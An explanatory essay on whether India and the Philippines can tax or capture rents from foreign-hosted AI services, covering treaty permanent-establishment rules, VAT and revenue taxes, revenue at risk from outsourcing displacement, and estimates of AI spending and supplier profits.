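# Can poorer states tax or capture rents from foreign-hosted AI services?

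## What does it mean to tax a rent, and why does foreign hosting get in the way?

A foreign-hosted AI service runs an AI model on computers in one country for customers in another, who pay a monthly subscription or a charge per use. Most of the companies that sell the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, but their customers live nearly everywhere. These include customers in countries such as India and the Philippines, which tax the wages, spending and profits of people who do office work for foreign clients. If AI takes over some of that work, income that used to pass through Manila or Bengaluru goes to the owners of the models instead. Whether the Philippines or India can tax any of it depends partly on law, and the relevant tax treaties still rest on a rule from 1928. It also depends on economics, because a company that pays a tax can often recover the money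 from its customers.

### Rent

Economists call profit "rent" when it is above what a business needs to keep supplying its product. Part of what the business needs is a normal return on its capital. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines this as the risk-adjusted return required to induce a particular investment. An explainer from the Australian National University (2019) gives the example of the only café on an island. Sales have to cover the café's costs and a normal return, or the owner would do better to close. If the owner then adds a dollar to every coffee because nobody else on the island sells any, the extra dollar is rent.

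The same thing in numbers, for an invented AI company: each subscriber in some country costs it $12 a month to serve, counting computing, support and a normal return on the capital that both use. At $20 a month it has 1,000 subscribers, and at $22 it would have 790. It charges $20, because that leaves $8,000 a month above cost, against $7,900 at the higher price. The $8,000 is rent. Now suppose the state takes either a quarter of the rent or a tenth of the revenue. At the $20 price both taxes raise exactly $2,000. What the company keeps each month is as follows:

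| | At $20, with 1,000 subscribers | At $22, with 790 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $8,000 | $7,900 |
| 25% tax on rent | $6,000 | $5,925 |
| 10% tax on revenue | $6,000 | $6,162 |

The tax on rent shrinks both columns in the same proportion, so $20 is still the best price. The same 1,000 people subscribe and the company bears the whole tax. The tax on revenue also takes a tenth of the money that covers costs. Selling to fewer people at a higher price is now more profitable, since each lost subscriber saves the company $12 that it could not deduct. The price rises to $22, 210 people give up the service, and the state collects $1,738 instead of $2,000. If subscribers cost nothing to serve, a tenth of revenue would be a tenth of rent and the price would stay at $20, but AI companies do have this cost because their models use computing power for every answer.

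This is why Korinek and Lockwood hold that taxing rents involves no efficiency cost, and why they expect such taxes to matter more if AI concentrates markets and produces monopoly profits. But rent is hard to identify. ANU calls the normal rate of return the most difficult and contested part of the definition, and AI makes it harder still, because a company pays to train a model before any subscriber pays to use it. Suppose the invented company needs $5,000 of its monthly $8,000 to repay that outlay with a normal return. Then only $3,000 is rent. Korinek and Lockwood call the other $5,000 a quasi-rent. It looks like surplus once the model exists, but investors would not have paid for the model without it. A tax that took half of the $8,000 would not change this month's price, but it would leave the company $1,000 short of what it needs, and if every country did the same, the next model might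 not get built.

In theory, a tax on cash flow solves this. The company deducts all its investment immediately but deducts no interest, and what remains over time is rent. This works only if the state treats losses as generously as gains, which few treasuries would want to do. Even then, high profits may be a reward for risk rather than rent. A country that only buys AI has a further problem, because it can see the sales but the company spends the training money elsewhere.

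### Source, residence and the rule of 1928

Two states have a claim on the profit of a company that sells across a border: the residence country, where the company is based for tax purposes, and the source country, or market country, where the customer is or where the payment comes from. In *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion*, a history written for the League of Nations, Carroll (1939) reports that after the First World War the combined taxes often exceeded half of a firm's income, and that some states taxed foreign firms merely for soliciting sales.

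In 1921 the League of Nations put the problem to four economists. In their 1923 report, they favoured taxing wealth where its owner lives rather than where it originates, and thought the most practical solution was for the country of origin to exempt non-residents altogether. The tax officials who took over the work doubted that this could suit two countries when one was the other's creditor. They also repeated the economists' remark that governments were "dominated by the desire to tax the foreigner", and added that developing states would find it difficult to give up taxes based on origin.

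In October 1928 experts from 27 countries met in Geneva and adopted a compromise in the form of three model treaties, all with the same concept of a permanent establishment. Carroll lists branches, mines and oilfields, factories, workshops, agencies, warehouses, offices and depots among the permanent establishments. A source country could tax a foreign company's business profit if the company had one of these on its territory. Dealing through an independent broker or commission agent did not count, and neither did simply having customers there.

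The rule has lasted. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the model that many tax treaties follow. Its *Commentary on Article 7 Concerning the Taxation of Business Profits* explains that until a foreign enterprise has a permanent establishment in another state, it "should not properly be regarded as ..." of that state to the extent that would justify taxing its profits. The United Nations (2019) reaffirms the concept in a note on its own model treaty. According to EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025), the most recent OECD revision, of November 2025, clarified when working from home can create a permanent establishment and offered a lower time threshold for extractive industries. Both changes concern people or equipment physically present in a country.

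Even a company with a permanent establishment in the source country owes tax there only on the profit attributable to that establishment. Tax authorities calculate this profit as if the establishment were a separate business, based on the functions it performs, the assets it uses and the risks it takes on. The OECD accepts that the profit may be zero even when the company as a whole makes money. It could well be close to zero for a small sales office of an AI company that trains, runs and manages its models elsewhere.

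The International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical presence was a plausible proxy for taking part in a market when treaty-makers chose it. Firms can now supply software, cloud computing or consulting at scale with no local presence. A state without a treaty can write a broader rule into its own law, but it must then enforce that rule against a company that has no staff or assets within its reach.

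### Consumption, revenue and profit

Most proposals for taxing foreign AI differ mainly in what they tax. A value-added tax (VAT) falls on final consumption. The seller adds it to the price, and a business that buys the service for its own work normally gets the tax back as a credit. A digital services tax falls on a large company's gross revenue from named services. Business customers get no credit for it, so it can accumulate in the prices of what they sell. A corporate income tax falls on profit after costs. Withholding taxes, which a local payer deducts from payments going abroad, are legally classed with income taxes, but most apply to the gross payment and so work more like a tax on revenue.

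On the hypothetical $20 subscription, a 10 percent VAT, a 10 percent revenue tax and a 25 percent profit tax would each come to $2 if nobody changed their behaviour. But people do respond to taxes, so economists distinguish legal liability (who must hand over the money) from incidence (who ends up poorer). Pass-through is the part of a tax that the seller shifts to buyers through higher prices.

Under the VAT, the company could keep the price at $20 with the tax included and be left with $6,182 a month. It could instead charge $22, lose the same 210 subscribers as before, and be left with $6,320, so it charges $22. The state collects $1,580, all from the 790 subscribers who now pay $2 more. The company also loses the $8 it used to make on each of the 210 who left, but nobody collects that money. Households therefore pay the same price under the VAT as under the revenue tax. With more than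 two prices to choose from, the company might well split the tax with its customers, and how it would split it in practice is an empirical question.

Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that taxes aimed at AI ultimately fall on people, and they prefer taxes that capture the rents of the digital era. Those people include shareholders, and the important thing for a poorer state is where the people bearing the tax live. A dollar taken from a foreign shareholder's rent is a gain to the Philippines, whereas a dollar taken from a subscriber in Manila moves from a resident to the government, which may be worth doing but leaves the country as a whole no richer.

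### A subscription in Manila

Suppose a bookkeeper in Manila pays $20 a month for an AI model and asks it to reconcile two ledgers. The request travels to a data centre abroad, where the model computes an answer that comes back within seconds. The model, a very large file of numbers produced by training, belongs to the parent company or to an affiliate that holds the group's intellectual property. The bookkeeper's contract may be with another affiliate in a third country. Such routing is common in digital trade. Hebous and colleagues find that advanced, emerging and developing economies all record between 21 and 31 percent of their digital services imports as coming from seven jurisdictions, including Ireland, where relatively little of the exports' value originates. The bookkeeper's payment leaves from a Philippine card or e-wallet.

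The Philippine tax authority can act on the payer and the payment, but it can't reach the computers, the intellectual property or the seller's side of the contract. Its task is easier if the bookkeeper's employer pays, because the firm files tax returns and wants to deduct the subscription as an expense. The state can order the firm to withhold tax from the payment or to report the VAT itself. Households don't reliably do either, so the state has to use a financial intermediary or make the foreign seller register and pay. Uruguay has designated financial intermediaries to withhold tax on audiovisual services that its residents buy over the internet, and Paraguay uses them for consumers' payments for digital services. More than 60 countries make foreign sellers register and pay VAT on electronic services and cheap imported goods, according to a count that Hebous and colleagues cite.

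Moving the computers to Manila would not obviously let the Philippines tax an AI company's profit. Tax officials first considered this question for online shops. Their draft, the OECD's *Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition in the Context of Electronic Commerce* (2000), ruled out websites as places of business because they have no physical existence. A server might count if the company owned or leased it and ran it itself, but space on another firm's server would not. Some governments objected even to counting a server the company ran itself, because customers neither know nor care where it is. By this reasoning, an AI company that bought computing from a Philippine data centre might still have no permanent establishment in the Philippines.

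Two other cases are harder to tax. If the bookkeeper uses a free version, no payment leaves Manila. Advertising may fund the service, but a withholding tax needs a local payer, and the advertiser may be abroad too. A digital services tax could still reach that revenue, because it can be based on where the viewers are. The harder of the two cases is a bank in Chicago that closes its Manila call centre and buys an AI service from a company in California. The Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, and the purchase that replaces them involves no user, buyer or payment there.

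To judge any proposal to tax foreign AI, we therefore have to ask both whether the state can collect money when someone uses the service and whether that money comes out of the foreign company's profit. The Philippines can collect a VAT on the bookkeeper's subscription, but its own residents may pay most or all of it. A tax on the company's rent would come out of its profit, but a treaty with the usual permanent-establishment rule does not let the Philippines levy one on a company that sells only from abroad.

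## How much public revenue depends on service exports, and what does AI do to it?

The Chicago bank's call centre belongs to an industry that earned $40 billion and employed about 1.9 million people in the Philippines in 2025, according to figures from the industry association IBPAP cited by the economist JC Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). AMRO, a regional economic monitor, put the industry's 2024 revenue at 8.2 percent of GDP and its share of services exports at about 64 percent. The Philippine central bank, which counts more narrowly, estimated outsourcing exports at $33.5 billion in 2025, out of $51.5 billion in services exports, according to Daily Guardian's *Philippine BOP swings to deficit in 2025*. That is a similar share, 65 percent.

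India's industry has about eight times the revenue and does more kinds of work. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), from the Indian industry association, estimates revenue of $315 billion in the year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. IT services brought in $149 billion and business process management, which includes call centres and back offices, $59 billion. The rest came from engineering research, software products and hardware. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* puts the workforce at 5.95 million, and NITI Aayog's *India’s Technology Services* (2026), from the government's policy think tank, puts the sector at nearly 7 percent of GDP. JKBFSL's *Exports of software services by Indian companies gain 7.3%* (2025) reports that a Reserve Bank of India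 survey found software services exports of $204.7 billion in the year to March 2025. That is a little over half of India's services exports.

The shares of GDP overstate the size of both industries because they compare sales with GDP, which counts only value added (what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses).

Philippine national taxes are roughly 14 percent of GDP. India's central taxes are nearly 12 percent, and state taxes bring the total to about 18. These averages don't measure how much tax revenue either country would lose with each dollar of outsourcing, because both tax some kinds of income much more heavily than others, and the Philippines deliberately taxes outsourcing companies lightly.

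### How the money reaches the treasury

Neither country earns VAT on the contract itself, because both apply a zero rate to exports. Most of the revenue comes from what happens to the money after the client pays.

Part of the export revenue becomes wages. A Philippine employee pays no income tax on the first ₱250,000 of annual taxable pay, 15 percent on the next ₱150,000 and 20 percent on the next ₱400,000. In India, since April 2025, a salaried employee can earn up to ₹1.275 million a year without owing income tax. Starting salaries at the big Indian firms are far below that, so the income tax comes from experienced staff.

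Employers and workers also pay social contributions. In the Philippines these go to pension and health funds rather than the government's budget, and the pension fund owes the worker a pension in return. India's main compulsory contribution goes into an account in the worker's name. A fall in contributions can leave a fund short of cash, but it also reduces what the fund must pay out later, so adding the fall to lost tax would be misleading.

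The workers then spend what is left. The Philippines charges 12 percent VAT on much of what they buy, and India's GST is mostly 5 or 18 percent. A Channel NewsAsia report carried by Hiru News describes an eatery near Manila where nearly all the customers are back-office workers, and quotes a property broker in Bengaluru as saying that outsourcing and IT staff are the largest group of home buyers. Indian states collect stamp duty on each home sale. City governments also collect property tax, but owners owe it even when an office is empty, so this revenue falls slowly.

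Foreign clients also bring in foreign currency. The Philippine current account, which adds up trade, income and transfers across the border, had a deficit of 3.3 percent of GDP in 2025, according to Metrobank. Outsourcing exports, which the central bank put at $33.5 billion, were about twice that deficit. Losing this foreign currency would affect the budget indirectly, by weakening the peso. A weaker peso makes the government's dollar debt more expensive to repay, but it also raises the peso value of imports, and so the VAT and customs duty on them.

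### Special zones

Company tax is the remaining channel, and the Philippines has given up much of it to attract the industry. A 1995 law offers tax breaks to businesses in special economic zones, and a zone can be a single office building. By AMRO's count, 71 percent of the 427 zones registered with the zone authority in 2024 were IT parks and centres.

Under rules passed in 2021 and amended in 2024, an exporter in a zone can pay no income tax for four to seven years. After that it can pay 5 percent of its gross income in place of nearly all other national and local taxes on the business. Gross income here means revenue minus the direct costs of the service, including the wages of the people who provide it. A company outside the scheme normally pays 25 percent of its profit.

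The World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025) reports that foreign companies own most Philippine contact-centre firms, tend to buy the local ones that succeed, and send their profits home. The Philippines therefore depends mainly on the workers for the public revenue and local income it gets from the industry.

### A lost $100 million contract

Suppose a US client ends a contract worth $100 million a year with a call-centre company in a Manila zone, and none of the workers finds another job that year. The industry earns $40 billion with 1.9 million workers, or about $21,000 per worker, so the contract employs about 4,750 people. I use an exchange rate of ₱60 to the dollar, rounded from the rate of about ₱61 implied by Philippine industry forecasts for 2026 in pesos and dollars.

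The rest requires assumptions. Each worker earns ₱500,000 a year, including the customary thirteenth month of pay, which makes the wage bill about 40 percent of the contract. Workers spend all their take-home pay, half of it on things that bear VAT, since fresh food, low rents and very small shops mostly do not. The company's gross income is 30 percent of revenue, its profit is 10 percent, and its tax holiday is over. With the tax and contribution rates of 2025, the annual losses are as follows:

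| Channel | How the loss arises | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages | About ₱27,800 per worker | $2.2 million |
| VAT on workers' spending | About ₱23,400 per worker | $1.9 million |
| Company tax | 5% of $30 million gross income | $1.5 million |
| Property and local taxes | The 5% tax replaces the company's own; the landlord still owes property tax | About zero at first |
| **Total tax** | | **$5.6 million** |
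| Pension and health contributions | 15% of monthly pay up to ₱35,000 for pensions, plus 5% of pay for health | $6.8 million |

The country also loses up to $100 million of foreign currency, less whatever the company and its workers would have spent on imports.

About three-quarters of the lost tax comes from taxes on wages and the spending they pay for. During a tax holiday, the company tax would be zero, so all of the lost tax would come from wages and spending. The table leaves out tax on dividends. If the company is a subsidiary and pays its $8.5 million of after-tax profit to a foreign parent, a 15 percent withholding tax would add about $1.3 million to the loss. A foreign company's branch registered in a zone owes no such tax on the profit it sends home.

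The result depends most on pay. If wages made up half the contract instead of 40 percent, income tax would nearly double, to $4.1 million, because the extra pay falls in the 20 percent band. Total lost tax would be about $7.9 million. A real workforce also includes managers who earn several times an agent's pay, so even at the same average pay it would owe more income tax than 4,750 identical workers.

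If all the workers found new jobs at half their old pay, the state would still be about $4.6 million short, assuming that the new employers paid no extra company tax. It would recover some of the VAT but no income tax, because their new pay of ₱250,000 is within the exemption.

Scaling the example up to the whole industry gives about $2.2 billion of tax a year, or roughly 3 percent of national tax revenue. That share is much smaller than the industry's 8 percent share of GDP. The estimate excludes tax from landlords, electricity companies and eateries, so the state would lose considerably more if the entire industry collapsed. To replace just what the state now collects directly, a tax on AI would have to raise about $2.2 billion a year from something other than purchases like the Chicago bank's.

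### The same contract in India

In India, company tax matters more. The largest outsourcing companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, are Indian and earn high profits. In July to September 2026, the operating margin was 24 percent at TCS and 21 percent at Infosys (Dhruvaraj 2026, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). At TCS's margin, a $100 million contract produces $24 million of profit. Most large Indian companies pay about 25 percent tax on profit, including surcharges. Losing the contract would therefore reduce company tax alone by about $6 million, more than all the tax in the Manila example.

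That is an upper estimate. Indian companies earn part of their profit through staff in the United States or Europe, where governments tax it first, and India credits that tax against its own. Some older offices in India's special economic zones still have tax holidays, though India stopped granting them to new units around 2021. Foreign companies also own part of the industry. NITI Aayog counts US multinationals among the country's largest employers, partly through "global capability centres", in-house offices that do a group's work from India. Such a centre usually charges its parent company its costs plus a modest mark-up, so it reports less profit per worker than TCS would.

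The difference in ownership also affects how tax revenue changes if a company keeps its contract but uses AI to do the work with fewer people. Suppose the company saves $10 million in wages and keeps the money as profit. On the assumptions above, the Philippines would lose about $1 million in income tax and VAT and gain at most $500,000 from the 5 percent tax. India would gain up to $2.5 million in company tax. If the lost jobs were junior ones, which yield no income tax, India could collect more tax overall even though workers lost wages.

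The company may not keep the savings, because its clients know that AI makes the work cheaper and can ask for a lower price. The Indian evidence suggests that companies share some of the savings with clients. Dhruvaraj credits AI-led productivity measures with helping companies largely maintain or improve their margins, but TCS's margin was unchanged from the previous quarter. If the savings go to US clients, India loses the tax on wages without gaining company tax to replace it.

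### Measures of exposure

Bjurman Bergman and Wang use two measures of how exposed Philippine jobs are to AI. They first sort jobs by type of task, and find that more than 40 percent of employment consists of routine mental or manual tasks that machines could take over. They also report an index that scores each occupation by how far the abilities it needs overlap with what AI can do. The score is lower where AI seems more likely to help a worker than to replace one, for instance because the job carries serious responsibility. When the scores are weighted by the number of people in each occupation, the Philippines is slightly more exposed than its income level would predict.

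Both measures cover the whole workforce, from farmers to bank clerks. Neither estimates when jobs will be lost, so they can't be used to forecast revenue. The index also builds on a 2021 assessment of AI's abilities, and AI has since become far more capable.

AMRO's evidence is more specific to outsourcing. Contact centres brought in 83 percent of the Philippine industry's revenue in 2024 and employed 89 percent of its workers. AMRO takes this concentration in traditional outsourcing as a sign of vulnerability. The inference is reasonable, but it is not an estimate of how many of the jobs AI can do.

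In *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines*, AMRO economist Tsang (2025) uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how much domestic value added results from one more unit of demand for an industry's output. The calculation includes value added by the industry's suppliers, their suppliers and so on. Outsourcing generates high domestic value added and uses few imports, while manufacturing and tourism generate less value added and use more imports. Losing a dollar of call-centre sales would therefore reduce income in the Philippines more than losing a dollar of electronics sales, much of which is spent on imported parts. However, value added includes the profit of foreign owners, so not all of the lost income would have gone to Filipinos.

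### What has happened to jobs so far

In July 2026 IBPAP cut its targets for 2028. Cruz (2026), in *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, gives the old and new figures, from which it is easy to work out revenue per worker:

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
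| 2028, new best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new downside case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

IBPAP cut its jobs and revenue targets by similar proportions, about 14 percent in the best case and about 26 percent in the downside case. If it had only expected AI to let companies do the same work with fewer people, it would have cut the jobs target by more than the revenue target. The similar cuts imply that IBPAP expects the industry to win less business than it had hoped. AI could be one reason, since a client that automates its own customer service does not need a contractor. But IBPAP also mentions slower decisions by buyers and competition from countries such as Egypt, Poland and Colombia, and it based the downside case on Philippine policy, talent and infrastructure.

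Punongbayan thinks the old target was too optimistic anyway. It required jobs to grow by about 9.6 percent a year. The new best case requires about 4 percent, close to the industry's 3.7 percent growth in 2025.

The projected revenue loss is much larger when the new targets are compared with the old ones than when they are compared with the present. Under the assumptions of the $100 million example, each worker brings in about $850 a year in income tax and VAT. In the downside case, the industry would employ 650,000 fewer people in 2028 than under the old target, and the state would collect about $550 million a year less than it might have expected. Compared with 2025, the industry would employ only 50,000 fewer people, and annual revenue would fall by about $43 million. Most of the larger loss is therefore revenue the state has never had, but it still matters to a government that planned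 its spending around the old target and to young people who would have taken those jobs.

Contact centres were still reporting growth in June 2026. Their association expected revenue to rise from ₱2.09 trillion to ₱2.20 trillion in 2026 and employment from 1.68 million to 1.73 million, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026). The association said that AI lets companies charge more for each worker. The same article reports that automation had already displaced some entry-level roles, and that further pay rises were uncertain after increases of 3 to 5 percent the year before. The forecasts warrant some caution because they come from the industry itself, but the employment count for 2025 is hard to reconcile with mass displacement.

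There is better evidence that hiring has slowed. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that by 2024, online job advertisements for call-centre and similar clerks in the Philippines had fallen to less than half their level in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Advertisements for shop assistants rose over the same period. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but a pandemic boom in digital work was also ending in late 2022. Shop assistants do not depend on US clients, so the comparison does not rule out weaker US demand. Companies may also advertise less because fewer people are leaving. In a survey of Philippine firms reported in the same study, 8 percent said AI had reduced jobs and 13 percent said it had added them.

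AI can slow hiring without anyone losing a job. Punongbayan cites research published in 2025 in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems resolved per hour by 15 percent. At that rate, 87 people can do the work of 100, and a company needs about 15 percent more business to keep all 100. The AI tools in that research predated ChatGPT, so with today's models a company could need much more new business.

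India's five largest IT companies together added a net 17 employees in the last nine months of 2025, down from 17,764 in the same months of 2024, according to People Matters' *TCS to Wipro*. TCS shed 25,816 people while the other four added 25,833, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Tech wreck*, and acquisitions accounted for part of the growth at some companies. India's technology industry as a whole expected to add 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026.

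The five have since resumed hiring. They added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, and TCS grew for a third quarter in a row, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). One analyst quoted there said this was not a revival and that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. A staffing executive saw an effect of AI in software maintenance, manual testing and basic support, where companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing.

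Income tax revenue may not recover even if headcount does. Business Standard reports that 60 to 65 percent of the net new employees were fresh graduates, who typically earn too little to pay income tax in India. Someone with ten years' experience is much more likely to pay it. If a company replaces an experienced employee who pays income tax with a graduate who doesn't, headcount stays the same but the state loses all the income tax on that job.

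Some people have clearly lost work to AI. Hiru News reports on a Philippine quality analyst who says AI replaced a team of more than 70, and an Indian programmer whose employer gave AI as the reason for a layoff. Such accounts are little evidence of how much work has been lost. Industry totals can't settle that either, because a growing industry might have grown faster without AI. Existing contracts may also delay the effect, since clients may wait until renewal to automate.

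The slowdown has other plausible causes besides AI. The rating agency ICRA projected revenue growth of 2 to 3 percent for its sample of Indian IT companies in the year to March 2026, and blamed weak demand as well as uncertainty about generative AI. The United States buys about 53 percent of India's software exports, according to the Reserve Bank of India, so a weak year there affects the whole industry. US politicians are also trying to bring call-centre work home. Punongbayan points to the Keep Call Centers in America Bill and to proposals from the US communications regulator, and thinks the prospect of restrictions alone could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines.

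The Philippine government loses as much revenue when a contract moves to a call centre in Ohio as when it moves to an AI company in California. But no AI company profits from the work that moves to Ohio, so even a perfectly designed tax on AI rents would not replace that revenue.

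## Which payments for AI can a poorer state reach, and who earns the profit?

When work does move to AI, a poorer state's chance of taxing the money depends on who buys the AI and where the buyer is. For the Philippines there are four cases:

| Who buys the AI | Example | Does the payment leave the Philippines? | Whom the state can order to collect tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local consumers | The Manila bookkeeper's subscription | Yes | The foreign seller, an app store or a card issuer |
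| A local firm | A retailer that uses AI to answer its customers | Yes | The firm |
| A local outsourcing firm | A call centre that gives its agents AI tools | Usually | The firm, if it is the one that pays |
| A foreign client | The Chicago bank that replaces its call centre | No | Nobody |

Many consumers pay through Apple's or Google's app store, which gives the state one large company to deal with. Mobile operators may offer another route. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that Google's and Perplexity's paid plans are available free through the Indian operators Jio and Airtel. If an operator pays the AI company for these accounts, the payer is a large Indian firm that the tax authority already knows. If the AI company gives the accounts away to win users, there is no payment to tax.

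Payments for AI are easier to tax when local firms make them. Hebous and colleagues conclude that withholding taxes work best when the payer is resident in the country, and less well when the only link to the country is that the users are there.

An outsourcing firm is a resident payer too, but its AI payments are harder to tax. Foreign companies own most Philippine contact-centre firms, and Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that multinationals in the industry rely on their own global tools. A parent in Texas could buy AI for its offices in Manila and Bogotá under a single contract, and the Philippine subsidiary would then pay only an internal charge, or nothing. The AI is also an input to an export. Taxing it makes serving the Chicago bank from Manila more expensive, but the bank can buy the same AI in Chicago without the tax. The tax might therefore encourage the bank to drop the call centre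 altogether.

If the bank does that, no Philippine tax on local AI use can collect anything from it, because the bank spends nothing in the Philippines. This case also does the most damage, because the Philippines loses the whole export contract. Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe an early shift to "services as software", in which an AI agent delivers the finished job rather than helping a worker do it. About two-thirds of developing countries' exports of digitally delivered services go to high-income countries, so most of the replacement purchases would happen there.

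The exporting country keeps some export income and tax revenue if its own company sells the AI agent. Suppose Infosys built a customer-service agent on a US model and sold it to the bank. India would still have an export and tax Infosys's profit, and Infosys would pay the US model company from India. Bjurman Bergman and Wang think IT services and software firms are better placed to do this than contact centres, which seldom have the staff to develop AI products. That favours India over the Philippines.

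### Two payments of $10 million

Two hypothetical payments help compare taxes on the AI purchases that the Philippines can reach. In the first, a Philippine retailer pays a foreign AI supplier $10 million a year, mostly based on use. The retailer is VAT-registered, sells only within the country and pays the ordinary 25 percent tax on its profit. In the second, Philippine consumers pay foreign suppliers $10 million a year in subscriptions, equivalent to about 42,000 people paying $20 a month or 208,000 paying $4. Both amounts exclude any tax on the AI, and none of the suppliers has a permanent establishment in the Philippines.

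Even without a special tax, the retailer's payment affects tax revenue because the retailer deducts it as an expense, which by itself reduces its company tax by $2.5 million. The retailer presumably buys the AI to save money, though. If it saves $14 million in wages, its profit rises by $4 million and it pays $1 million more in company tax. At the rates in the call-centre example, the state loses about $1.4 million in income tax and VAT from the workers, so it is about $400,000 worse off. But when a Manila call centre loses its contract to AI in the United States, no Philippine company makes a larger profit to offset the lost taxes on wages.

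### What India and the Philippines spend

It is hard to find out how much either country pays for foreign AI. Trade statistics count AI subscriptions as computer services, along with ordinary software and cloud storage. Routing through countries such as Ireland also makes it harder to tell where the supplier really is.

The evidence about use is better. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reports that India accounts for roughly one in five downloads of generative AI apps worldwide. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had 180 million monthly users in India in January 2026 and Google's Gemini had 118 million, according to poweredbyai.app's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. OpenAI's managing director for India has since said that the country ranks first in weekly ChatGPT users and that ChatGPT's audience there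 has doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) adds that the executive gave no total and said it was difficult to turn use into paid subscriptions.

The spending is small by comparison. Indians spent just over $300 million on in-app purchases, including games, in the first quarter of 2026 (Shivam, 2026, *India leads mobile app downloads, usage, but spending gap persists*). At that rate, they spend about $1.2 billion a year, and AI subscriptions can be only part of that. The figure has large gaps because Sensor Tower counts only purchases through Google Play and Apple's App Store. It excludes advertising, other Android stores, subscriptions bought on websites, and nearly everything that businesses buy under contract.

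Users in India might spend roughly $30 million to $150 million a year in the ChatGPT app alone. This assumes that the app now takes $3 billion a year worldwide, and that an Indian install brings in between a fiftieth and a tenth as much as an American one. Appfigures' *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future* reported that worldwide spending in the app passed $3 billion in its first 32 months. Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs* reported in 2025 that India had 13.7 percent of the app's installs since its launch and the United States 10.3 percent, but that US users had provided more than 38 percent of its revenue.

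Free plans hold this number down, perhaps temporarily. On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan. After that year, the plan renews at ₹399 a month, a little over $4, unless the user cancels, according to Business Today. If ChatGPT's monthly users in India have doubled to 360 million, each 1 percent who pay for a year of Go would add about $180 million. Figures from early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what India will spend in 2027. An analyst quoted by poweredbyai.app expects pressure for low prices to continue, and expects cheap plans and bundles with phone contracts to be important.

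OpenAI may still earn money from users who never pay. The company announced in August that it would bring advertising to India, and IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) describes India as one of OpenAI's largest markets. When an Indian company buys an advertisement, the state has a resident payer.

Businesses probably spend much more than consumers. At Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, charges for use brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so the split would be different at OpenAI, but app-store data would miss most of the money at a company like this. Two crude calculations give an idea of the scale:

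| Calculation | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 monthly subscription for every worker in the technology or outsourcing industry | $1.4 billion a year | $460 million a year |
| Spending on Anthropic's models in proportion to the country's share of world GDP | $2.4 billion a year | $270 million a year |

The first calculation uses the industries' 5.95 million and 1.9 million workers. Many of them have no paid subscription, while a software developer can use far more than $20 a month. The second multiplies Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 by four and assumes that India has 3.5 percent of world GDP and the Philippines 0.4 percent. Poorer countries probably spend less on AI for each dollar of GDP, which makes the result too high, although leaving out OpenAI, Google and every other supplier has the opposite effect.

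Reasonable working figures for annual spending on AI are about $2 billion in India and $400 million in the Philippines, though either could be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, a tax on local purchases would fall far short of replacing the revenue at risk. The Philippines collects roughly $2.2 billion a year directly from outsourcing, and a tax that took the entire $400 million would replace less than a fifth of that. Spending on AI would have to grow many times over before a tax at an ordinary rate could replace the outsourcing revenue.

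### Profits along the supply chain

A state can tax rent only if there is rent to tax, and the company that bills customers for an AI service may not earn much. Anthropic's recently published accounts illustrate the problem. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 2 November, gives its legal home as Delaware and its head office as San Francisco, so its residence country is the United States. From July to September, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for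 matching donations.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or 56% of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Unlike operating profit, net profit is after tax and includes gains and losses on investments, but that difference can't account for a gap this wide.

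Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion for the quarter, or 58 percent of revenue. If a supplier with the same costs relative to revenue received the Philippine retailer's $10 million, it would spend $5.8 million on computing and infrastructure and $4.5 million on everything else, and would lose about $300,000. A 25 percent tax on the supplier's profit would therefore raise nothing, even if a treaty allowed the Philippines to levy it.

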